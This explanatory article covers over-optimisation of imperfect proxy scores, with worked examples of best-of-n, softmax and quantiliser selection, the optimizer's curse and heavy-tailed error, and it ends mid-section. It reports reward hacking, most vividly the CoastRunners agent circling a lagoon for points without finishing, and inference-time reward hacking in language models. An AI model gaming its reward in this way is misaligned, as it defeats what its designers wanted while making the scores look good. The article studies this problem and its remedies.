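# Over-optimisation of imperfect proxy objectives, and randomised or soft selection as a remedy

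## Scores, goals and selection rules

Over-optimisation can occur when someone ranks options by an imperfect score and searches hard for the top of the ranking. Up to a point, a stronger search brings better options. Past that point, the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls, because the search turns up more and more options whose scores are too high for their quality. The problem occurs in economics, public administration and machine learning. One family of remedies deliberately weakens the search. The chooser picks at random among options that score well instead of always taking the top one, or gives high scorers better odds without making any of them certain to be chosen.

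A standard example comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which most players try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described training a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible, to play it. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing well enough, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

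The true objective is what the designers want, here a fast finish. The proxy, or score, is the measurable substitute the agent uses to rank its options, here the points. The learning itself worked correctly. The AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) later noted that the reward for hitting targets had made circling the optimal strategy, so a better learning algorithm would presumably only have found the lagoon sooner. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in the proxy instead of doing the task.

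The assumption behind the benchmark was reasonable. Clark and Amodei point out that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, and in games played that way, higher scores probably do accompany better racing. This stopped being true once a search for points led to a way of playing that people hardly ever use.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar breakdown in monetary policy. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an online encyclopedia entry apparently by Goodhart, central banks in the early 1970s began using the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had picked.

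Goodhart stated the general lesson at a conference in Sydney that year. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...", in the wording that Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) repeat in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, he called this a throwaway line in a speech. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, explains that these regularities are genuine rather than flukes, but depend heavily on the institutions operating when people collected the data.

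The popular form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is later and broader. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* traces this sentence to page 308 of *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities.

Neither sentence is much use to someone who has to choose by a score. They don't specify which errors in the score matter, although random noise in a measurement is a very different defect from a lagoon full of reappearing targets. They also don't specify how much selection pressure is too much, and picking the best of a million candidates applies far more than picking the better of two. They don't give the size of the loss or guarantee that there is one, since the correlation between score and quality can weaken among the selected options while those options remain better than average.

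Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, observe that nobody had laid the law out formally, and they use the name for several distinct mechanisms. They describe the whole class as cases where further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". A chooser needs to respond differently to ineffective optimisation than to harmful optimisation.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They found that when every randomised strategy is available, no imperfect proxy is unhackable unless one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every score in use is therefore hackable in principle, so the chooser needs to know whether a particular selection rule, applied at a particular strength, will reach the cases where the proxy misleads.

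### Four rules on one list

The base distribution is the distribution of options before any selection, such as the games that human players produce or the answers that a language model gives before any tuning or filtering. Suppose a language model gives one of five answers to a question, A to E, each with probability one fifth. A reward model, which is a second model trained to predict human ratings, scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively.

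An option's score rank is the share of the base distribution that scores lower. A has rank 0, B has 0.2, and E has 0.8; on a long list, the top rank is close to 1. Ranks make scores in different units comparable, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) converts all scores to ranks before analysing selection. The value-by-rank curve, which the chooser usually can't see, plots the average true value of options at each score rank.

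Here are four ways to choose from the list:

- Take the maximum. The rule returns E every time.
- Best-of-n: draw n options from the base distribution and keep the one with the highest score. With n = 2, E wins whenever it turns up in at least one of the two draws, which has probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With n = 10 the figure is 89 per cent, so best-of-n approaches the maximum as n grows.
- Draw at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 0.4 this is a coin toss between D and E. The rule is a quantiliser, a name from a paper by Jessica Taylor that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced; MIRI is a research institute in Berkeley.
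- Softmax weighting: multiply each option's base probability by exp(β × score) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0 nothing changes, and as β grows the rule approaches the maximum.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 4% | 12% | 20% | 28% | 36% | 3.80 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% | 64% | 4.45 |
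| Top two-fifths | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 4.50 |
| Maximum | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.00 |

Softmax weighting depends on the values of the scores, while the other rules depend only on their order. If the reward model gave E 50 points instead of 5, softmax would return E almost every time, but the percentages in the other rows would stay the same.

A language model has far too many possible answers to list, so nobody can take the true maximum over them or compute the softmax weights exactly. Best-of-n is appealing largely because it only needs a sample of answers. Soft best-of-n, the softmax version, draws n answers and picks one of them with probability proportional to exp(β × score). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a way to move smoothly between the original distribution and the reward-maximising one.

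### Selection strength and KL divergence

All of these rules move probability from low scorers to high scorers. A rule's selection strength is how much it moves. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Garbacea and Veitch, 2024) writes best-of-n and most methods of training a model towards a reward in a single form, as the base probability times a weight that never falls as the score rises. For best-of-n, if no two options tie, the weight is n × (score rank)ⁿ⁻¹. With n = 4, an option at the very top (score rank 1) becomes four times as likely as before, and an option in the middle (score rank 0.5) becomes half as likely (4 × 0.5³ = 0.5).

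The usual yardstick for the size of the whole shift is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each option, divide its probability under the rule, p, by its base probability, b, and take the logarithm of that ratio. Then average these logarithms, weighting each by p:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / b)

The coin toss between D and E raises the probability of each from 0.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.5, and never returns any other option, so the KL divergence is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Taking the maximum raises E's probability by a factor of 5, which gives ln 5, or about 1.61. Leaving the base distribution unchanged gives 0. A rule that sometimes returned an option the base distribution never produces would have an infinite KL divergence.

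For best-of-n on a long list without ties, the weight above leads to a simple formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n. That comes to 0.19 for n = 2, 1.40 for n = 10 and 3.62 for n = 100. Each tenfold increase in sampling therefore adds only about two units. (Best-of-2 on the five answers comes to 0.18, slightly under the formula, because the same answer can turn up twice.)

KL divergence measures how much a selection rule changes the probabilities of the options, but does not account for how harmful those options are. A rule that moves very little probability can still do great harm if it moves it to a disastrous option.

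### Three kinds of shortfall

Whether the movement helps depends on the answers' true values. Suppose that the scores of A, B, C and D equal their true values, and that only E's score is wrong. The table gives the average true value under each rule, in order of KL divergence, for three possible true values of E.

| Rule | KL divergence | E is worth 4.5 | E is worth 3 | E is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
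| No selection | 0 | 2.90 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.18 | 3.62 | 3.08 | 2.36 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.61 | 4.13 | 3.18 | 1.91 |
| Top two-fifths | 0.92 | 4.25 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Maximum | 1.61 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

If E is worth 4.5, the highest-scoring answer is worth less than its score of 5. This is the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be worth less than that estimate. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. But E is still the best answer on the list, and every softer rule does worse, so the chooser should pick E and expect it to be worth less than 5.

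With E worth 3, taking the maximum returns a true value of 3.00, while the draw from the top two-fifths returns 3.50, even though the average score rises from 4.50 to 5.00. Over-optimisation is the range in which stronger selection still raises the proxy but lowers the true objective. Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking in nearly the same terms, and they call the selection strength at which the true reward peaks the hacking threshold. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a real case, in which the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, first rose and then fell as n increased.

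Selecting past the peak can lower the result without taking it below the result of no selection. With E worth 3, even the maximum beats no selection, which yields 2.60. Manheim and Garrabrant, discussing a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking, likewise note that extreme interventions can be less effective than moderate ones without making the overall outcome worse than it would be with no optimisation.

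If E is worth only 1, taking the maximum does give a worse result than no selection, 1.00 against 2.20. The boat is an example of this if human play is the base distribution and finishing the race is the objective, because an ordinary human game would have served the designers better than the agent's high-scoring one. The score is still useful when applied less strongly, since best-of-2 and the draw from the top two-fifths both beat no selection. The result also depends on how a rule spreads its probability, as well as how far it moves from the base distribution. Softmax weighting has a smaller KL divergence than the draw from the top two-fifths, but it fails to beat no selection because it returns E 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the draw.

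Gentle selection also fails if E is bad enough. When E's true value is −5, no selection yields 1.00, best-of-2 yields 0.20 and the other rules do worse. Khalaf and colleagues call this pattern immediate decline. They conclude that when a proxy is always at odds with the true reward, the best policy is the base distribution. They also describe a less intuitive case, reward grokking, in which the true reward falls under weak selection and recovers under strong selection.

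The chooser needs different measurements to tell these cases apart. Comparing the chosen option's true value with its score can reveal only disappointment. Detecting over-optimisation requires true values at two or more selection strengths. Finding out whether selection has helped at all requires a sample of the base distribution, which is easy to forget to collect once a score is available.

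## Why the chosen option disappoints

A chosen option can fall short of its score even when the score has no systematic error. Smith and Winkler showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) for decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several plans and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In their opening example, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an executive hears that an innovative investment has a large positive expected value. The analysis seems fair to her, but she is still a bit sceptical, and Smith and Winkler conclude that her scepticism is justified.

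### Unbiased scores, biased winner

A score is unbiased if its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. Even when every option on a list has an unbiased score, the highest score is too high on average, because an option usually reaches the top partly by being good and partly by having an error in its favour. If someone picks an option before seeing the scores, its score remains unbiased.

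*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Write μ for an option's true value and v for its score. Let k be the option with the highest score and m the option with the highest true value, which the chooser can't identify. Then

μₖ − vₖ ≤ μₖ − vₘ ≤ μₘ − vₘ

The first step holds because k has the highest score, and the second because m has the highest true value. The identity of m does not depend on the scores, so its score is unbiased and the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the chooser's surprise after the decision, must therefore average zero or less. It averages exactly zero only if m always has the highest score.

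In Smith and Winkler's example, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates of their values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the gap is about two standard deviations, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes.

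The gap narrows when the true values differ, because a lucky error is then less likely to lift the wrong option to the top. The 2006 paper overstated how fast it narrows, owing to a mistake in a simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures, some of which appear here in units of the error's standard deviation:

| Separation between the true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
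|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a separation of 1, the original paper had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

Disappointment is greatest in the top row, where all three options are equally good and the choice makes no difference. A large disappointment is therefore weak evidence that the chooser should have picked something else. The statistician Andrew Gelman also argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a naive estimate of what the optimiser's decisions will yield is too optimistic, even though the decisions themselves aren't bad.

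Gelman had worked on the same bias independently with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, in a 2007 paper on decision trees. In such a tree, chance leads to one of many branches, and the decision-maker then picks one of two options on that branch. Averaging over many branches doesn't reduce the bias, because the estimate for each branch is too high on average. If the two options on each branch are equally good and their errors have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated value of the tree is 0.56 too high on average.

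The optimizer's curse is related to the older winner's curse, which affects auction bidders who overestimate the prize. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1971 article on competitive bidding by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, published in a petroleum journal. Gelman agrees that the two curses have a similar mathematical structure. In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one thing, while in Smith and Winkler's problem one person estimates the values of many options.

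People who run online experiments also call the chooser's problem the "winner's curse", a term from auctions. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes platforms that use the same experiment to select a treatment and to measure its effect, which makes the measured effects of the selected treatments too large. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias for decision rules fitted to data and relates it to overfitting in machine learning, where a model performs better on the data used to fit it than on new data.

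### One hundred options with normal errors

Three equal options are a special case because no choice is better than another. Suppose instead that 100 options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is the true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

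The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. True values and errors are equally spread out, so each accounts on average for half of any high score, and the top scorer's true value averages only about 1.77.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior, which is the distribution of true values that the chooser assumes before seeing any scores. With normal true values and normal errors, this comes down to pulling every score some way towards the prior mean, which statisticians call shrinkage:

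corrected estimate = prior mean + α × (score − prior mean)

α = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Here both variances are 1, so α is one half and the correction reduces 3.55 to 1.77. The correction is small when scores are very accurate, because α is then close to 1. When scores are very noisy, α is close to 0 and the chooser should expect little more than the prior mean.

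Selection doesn't bias the corrected estimate, because that estimate is already the average true value of options with the given score. Once the chooser knows that an option scored 3.55, learning that it beat 99 others adds no information about its error. A 2026 version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* checks this in a simulation of 10,000 experiments, keeping only those whose raw estimates pass a standard significance test. With the right prior, the shrunk estimates for the remaining experiments were unbiased at every threshold tested.

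The correction doesn't change which option the chooser should pick here. All 100 options have the same prior mean and the same α, so a higher score always means a higher corrected estimate. The top scorer is still the best choice, but the chooser should expect 1.77 from it rather than 3.55.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that picking the option with the highest corrected estimate yields, on average, at least as much true value as picking the one with the highest raw score. Picking at random among the scored options can't improve on the highest corrected estimate either, because the expected true value of any such rule is a weighted average of the corrected estimates, which can't exceed the largest of them. This holds for any shape of error, provided that the chooser's prior and error model are right.

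In the example, soft selection reduces disappointment but gives a worse result. An option picked at random from the ten highest scorers has a true value of only about 1.2, roughly 30 per cent less than the top scorer's. Its score is about 2.45, so the gap between score and true value also falls, from 1.77 to about 1.2.

A longer list doesn't change this:

| Options scored | Top scorer's average score | Top scorer's average true value |
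|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The gap between the two columns keeps growing, but the true value grows too, so there is no over-optimisation at any list length. A chooser who searched less because the gap was widening would lose value.

Better measurement helps. With perfect scores, the top scorer among 100 options would have a true value of 2.51 instead of 1.77. Cutting the error's standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 would raise that value from 1.77 to 2.24, which is most of the difference.

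### When the chooser knows some options less well

The ranking stayed the same because every option had the same α. It may change when some scores are less reliable than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's article gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box held 50 coins and was labelled accurately. The other nine held 45 coins each, but their labels included random noise of up to about 20 coins in either direction. Five of those nine labels showed more than 50, and the highest showed 60. Anyone who chose the box with the highest label would have got five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box held.

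The same thing happens on the list of 100 options if the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for half the options and 3 for the other half, with the true values spread as before in both halves. For the precisely measured options α is still one half, but for the imprecisely measured ones it is 1/(1 + 9), or one tenth. An imprecise option therefore needs five times the score of a precise one to get the same corrected estimate.

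Large errors also produce the most extreme scores. On average, the best-scoring precise option scores 3.18 and is worth 1.59, while the best-scoring imprecise option scores 7.11 and is worth 0.71. An imprecise option has the highest raw score overall more than 99 times in 100.

| Rule | Average score of the pick | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw score | 7.11 | 0.71 |
| Random pick from the ten highest raw scores | about 4.5 | about 0.6 |
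| Highest corrected estimate | 3.18 | 1.59 |

The correction more than doubles the true value of the chosen option. Picking at random from the ten highest raw scores doesn't help, because about nine of those ten scores are also imprecise. The chooser needs to know which scores are unreliable.

Without that knowledge, a higher score can mean a lower expected value. On this list, an option that scores 2.5 is worth 0.64 on average, while one that scores 4.5 is worth only 0.52. About 39 per cent of the options that score 2.5 are precise ones, but fewer than 4 per cent of those that score 4.5 are. A mixture of two normal errors is therefore enough to make the value-by-rank curve dip. In this case the curve recovers further up, and the highest scorers again have the highest expected value for someone who can't tell the two groups apart.

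α depends on how large the error is compared with the real differences between options, so a large error alone doesn't justify a heavy discount. If the true values of the imprecise options also had a standard deviation of 3, α would be one half for them too. Their high scores would then deserve as much trust as the other options' scores, and the option with the highest raw score would again be the right choice. A chooser who discounted every option just for being speculative would miss the best ones.

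### When the prior or the error model is wrong

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes a puzzle about the correction. If a chooser assumes an extremely wide spread of true values, α is close to 1 and the corrected estimates are nearly the same as the raw scores. The winner's raw score is biased, yet the proof seems to imply that its corrected estimate is unbiased. However, the proof assumes that the true values actually follow the prior. If they were that widely spread, errors would rarely put the wrong option on top, and there would be little bias to remove.

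In the first example, with equal errors, suppose the chooser assumes the true values have a standard deviation of 3 when it is really 1. The chooser then sets α at 0.9, expects the top scorer to be worth 3.19 and gets 1.77. The forecast is too high, but the choice is still correct.

When the errors are unequal, the same mistake leads to a worse choice. The chooser now sets α at 0.9 for the precise options and 0.5 for the imprecise ones. The corrected estimate averages 2.86 for the best precise option and 3.56 for the best imprecise one, so the chooser will usually take the imprecise option and get less than half the value. A wrong error model can do just as much damage. A chooser who believes all the errors are equally large will apply the same α to every option, which leaves the raw-score ranking unchanged.

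A chooser can estimate α by scoring a sample of options twice. If the errors in the two sets of scores are equally large and independent of each other and of the true values, the correlation between the sets equals α. With the errors in the first example, it would be about 0.5. For a chooser who is unsure of the prior mean, Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which in effect shrinks the scores towards a blend of the assumed mean and the average score. Mudd and colleagues warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably especially after selection. Their method adds a shrinkage factor specific to each experiment to limit the damage from a bad prior.

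Critics doubt that decision-makers can usually find a good prior. Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* that the correction may work very well for organisations with many past estimates and precisely measured results to compare them with. Most charitable programmes have no such record, and some of the causes donors compare are entirely new. Smith objects that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution", so the solution, which Muehlhauser had called "rather straightforward", replaces a hard problem with one that only looks easier.

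Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, had suggested relying on intuition for the prior, because a formal one leaves out much of what people know. Smith agrees that intuitions deserve weight, but says that using them this way is ordinary critical thinking and that calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

Smith's objection matters most when the options differ greatly in how well anyone understands them, as when a donor compares a well-studied health programme with research on a distant catastrophe. The choice then depends on α, and a guessed α may be off by a factor of ten. When the scores are about equally reliable and the prior is the same for every option, the objection affects only the forecast, because the chooser can pick the top scorer without knowing α. Smith doesn't offer a formula to replace the correction. His argument doesn't favour raw scores either, since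 ranking by them amounts to guessing that α is the same for every option.

Some commenters under Muehlhauser's article made a more basic objection, that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates with the same problem. This is wrong if the prior and error model are correct, because the new estimates already account for the score that led to the selection, but the worry is reasonable if either is incorrect. It is also uncertain how often the curse causes serious losses in practice. According to a Chinese-language summary of *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler said that the curse may be hard to demonstrate with real data.

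A chooser can also get an unbiased forecast without a prior by measuring the winner again. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that the average surprise is zero if the chooser uses one set of scores to choose and a second, independent set to forecast. In the example with 100 options and equal errors, a fresh score for the winner would average 1.77. Machine learning researchers do the same when they choose a model on one part of their data and test it on a held-out part. Double Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method by Hado van Hasselt, likewise uses one set of value estimates to pick the best action and another to evaluate it.

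One drawback of splitting the evidence is that data held back for the forecast can't improve the choice. Removing bias can also make an estimate noisier. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a comparison of corrections for randomised experiments, points out that this extra noise makes it harder to judge whether the winner beats the default option. It recommends matching the correction to the purpose and to the size of effect the experimenter expects.

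The second measurement's errors must also be independent of the first's. Remeasuring removes the luck in the first score, but leaves any flaw that both measurements share. If the boat in CoastRunners had repeated the lagoon strategy, it would have scored about as many points and still not finished the race.

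## Which score errors make stronger selection harmful

A scoring error that persists when options are remeasured can make stronger selection harmful, depending on where the overrated options rank, because a stronger rule takes more of its picks from the highest ranks.

### Reading the value-by-rank curve

Let g(u) be the height of the value-by-rank curve at score rank u. Since best-of-n weights rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹, the average true value of its pick is

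∫ g(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

A quantiliser returns the plain average of g over the top fraction:

(1/q) × ∫ g(u) du, for u from 1 − q to 1

Each formula is a weighted average of g, and stronger selection moves the weights towards higher ranks. If g never falls as rank rises, this shift can't reduce the average. Softer selection can therefore help only if g falls somewhere among the top ranks that the stronger rule favours. For the 100 options with equal normal errors, g rises across all ranks, so picking at random from the ten highest scorers lost value.

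A fall over a short stretch can do a lot of damage. Suppose every option's true value equals its rank, except that the top 5 per cent of options are worthless. Best-of-n then yields n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ on average:

| Draws (n) | Average score rank of the pick | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The score puts 95 per cent of the options in the right order, yet with 14 or more draws best-of-n does worse than no selection. Khalaf and colleagues built a similar flaw into a reward model's scores for 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made true value fall as the score rose within a top slice of the answers, and kept it equal to the score everywhere else. True value under best-of-n again rose and then fell as n grew. With a top slice of only 5 per cent, a well-tuned soft best-of-n gained about 10 per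 cent over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

Slightly lowering a quantiliser's q removes the lowest-ranked options from the draw. This raises the average value of the draw if those options are worth less than the average of the ones that remain, and lowers it if they are worth more. When the top 5 per cent of options are worthless, lowering q raises the average until q = 0.31, where the options at the cut-off and the average of those above it are both worth 0.69.

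As selection strengthens, a smaller part of g matters. The winner of a large best-of-n comes from the top 1/n of the base distribution by score about 63 per cent of the time, and from the top 3/n about 95 per cent of the time. So to predict what best-of-1,000 will return, the chooser needs true values for options in the top 0.3 per cent. A random sample of 200 options contains fewer than one of these on average.

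### Four shapes as selection strengthens

Khalaf and colleagues have a theorem about how true value responds as selection strengthens. It allows at most one change of direction, which leaves four shapes: steady gain, gain then loss, loss then gain, and steady loss. The theorem has three conditions:

- Whenever selection strengthens, the higher-scoring of any two options becomes more likely relative to the other.
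- The proportional rate at which an option's probability grows with selection strength is higher for higher-scoring options, and it varies continuously with the score.
- True value is bounded and never negative. Adding a constant can remove negative values.

Best-of-n meets the theorem's conditions on the selection rule, but the theorem is too strong as stated. It can fail when true value is high in two separate ranges of score rank. For example, if options are worth 1 at ranks 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.99 to 1, and 0 elsewhere, the expected true value under best-of-n is 0.41 with one draw, 0.63 with three, 0.29 with 25 and 0.63 with 100, so it rises, falls and rises again. The proof applies a result about averages of one fixed function to a function that changes with selection strength.

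The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if g changes direction at most once. For example, if g rises and then falls, stronger selection brings either a gain followed by a loss or a steady loss. Someone who has seen true value peak and decline should therefore check that g has no second rise before concluding that the peak is the best available setting.

Khalaf and colleagues infer the shape from the slope of g at the lowest and highest ranks. The slope at the lowest ranks is a poor guide, because every rank already has equal weight when there is no selection. Suppose g rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of the ranking and then falls steadily back to 0. Their table would predict a gain followed by a loss, but the average is 0.50 with no selection and 0.37 with best-of-2, and it keeps falling as selection gets stronger.

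The correlation between true value and score rank is a better guide to weak selection. Best-of-2 beats no selection if and only if that correlation is positive, because the difference between their average true values is twice the covariance of value and rank. A positive correlation does not show whether strong selection helps, because that depends on g, the average true value at each score rank, near the top. If g falls all the way to the highest rank, increasing the number of draws will eventually lower the average true value of the selected option. When g falls only in the top 0.01 per cent, this decline may not appear until the chooser takes thousands of draws.

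### Errors unrelated to quality

Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error, so that good and bad options are equally likely to be overrated by any given amount. Suppose also that the chooser accepts only options that score above a threshold, as a quantiliser does. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023) showed in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that what happens to the average true value of the accepted options as the threshold keeps rising depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

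An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that heavy-tailed error can erase the whole gain from selection. Write V for the true value, X for the error and t for the threshold. The average true value above the threshold returns to the base average as t rises if:

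- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, it is usually because one of them is very large.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that tᵖ × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) tends to zero for some p above 1.

By contrast, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises if V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and the errors have tails light enough that Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) tends to zero as t grows. Normal errors have such tails.

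The two results differ because a very high score can come from value and error both being fairly large, or from one of them being extreme. If value V and error X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to come from 3 units of each as from error alone. Selected options therefore tend to have some of each. If both instead have densities proportional to exp(−√|x|), the score is 2.8 times as likely to come from error alone as from the even split. Almost all of a high score then comes from one component, and if the error has the heavier tail, that component is nearly always the error.

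A list with only two levels of quality shows how this affects selection. Half the options are worth 1 and the other half are worth 0, so the average true value is the share of good options. The table gives that share for three kinds of independent error:

| Error | All options | Top half | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 50% | 69% | 87% | 95% | 97% |
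| Exponential, Pr(X > x) = e^(−x) | 50% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, Pr(X > x) = 1/x² for x above 1 | 50% | 78% | 65% | 55% | 52% |

Under the power law, a good option needs an error of at least 100 to score 101 or more, and a bad one needs an error of at least 101. These errors have probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,201, so the good option is only about 2% more likely to reach that score. With exponential error, a good option is e times as likely as a bad one to pass any high threshold. With normal error, this ratio grows as the threshold rises.

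Whether heavy-tailed error is harmful depends on how it compares with the true values. If the true values have the heavier tail, Thomas and Kwa's theorem applies with the roles of V and X swapped. Selection then finds extreme true values, and the errors of the selected options are ordinary on average. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipping the program's rewards to remove extreme scores would leave it with no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

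Stronger selection can also be harmful when error is light-tailed, since the theorem covers only the limit of very strong selection. The list on which half the errors had a standard deviation of 1 and half had a standard deviation of 3 has light-tailed, independent error, but its g still dips. A draw from its top 17 per cent yields 0.61 on average, compared with 0.58 from the top 7 per cent and 0.72 from the top 1.4 per cent. If the errors are independent and normal with the same standard deviation, g never falls, whatever the distribution of true values.

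To find out which case applies to language models, Kwa and colleagues had two reward models each score 30,000 strings of random tokens. The larger model also scored 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal for the smaller model on random strings and for the larger model on the chat model's output, but were ambiguous for the larger model on random strings. This is evidence of light tails, but it comes from scores rather than errors, and 16,000 samples are too few to measure one-in-a-million events. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring strings, and they acknowledge that a stronger search might find heavier tails.

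Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had earlier found clear over-optimisation in reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true value were not independent. They say Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward models may also have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models they tested themselves.

### What it takes to fall below the base average

In the power-law row of the table, true value falls back towards 50 per cent but never goes below it. An error X that is independent of true value can't push it lower under any rule that never gives an option less weight for having a higher score, such as best-of-n, softmax or a quantiliser. Independence means that good and bad options have the same distribution of errors, so the scores of options worth v + 1 have the same distribution as those of options worth v, shifted up by one. Better options therefore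 receive at least as much weight on average as worse ones, and the rule can't return less than the base average. With a threshold t, for instance, an option worth v passes with probability Pr(X > t − v), which can't fall as v rises.

A result below the base average therefore shows that the error depends on quality. The options the rule favours must be worse than average but have scores inflated enough to put them near the top. The boat that circled the lagoon is an example.

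A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's article objected to calling a result "catastrophic" when it is no worse than the starting point. Thomas and Kwa had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a model losing an old skill while learning a new one. They replied that if a company tried to make a language model safer and ended up with one no safer than the untuned model, that would be a bad outcome.

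The independence assumption drew stronger criticism. One commenter thought it implausible because a proxy usually works well in the domain that motivated it and badly in others. For example, an expert can judge ordinary research proposals, but the expert's opinion would no longer be a good guide to a proposal's quality if the proposal were designed with superhuman skill to manipulate the expert. Thomas and Kwa agreed that the assumption is strong, and one of them guessed that a weaker one might be enough, such as light-tailed errors at every level of true value.

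This turned out to be false, even if the errors also average zero at every true value. In the counterexample, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. If every option had errors of that size, an option's expected value would be a fifth of its score, so it would grow without limit as the score rose. Making the score perfectly accurate outside that range, including for the best options, makes strong selection far less useful. Almost every option that scores 10 is then a mediocre one with a huge error, because a true value of 10 is far rarer. As the score rises, the expected value now approaches a limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but the calculation puts it at 1, because the mediocre options worth 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score.

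### Features left out of the score

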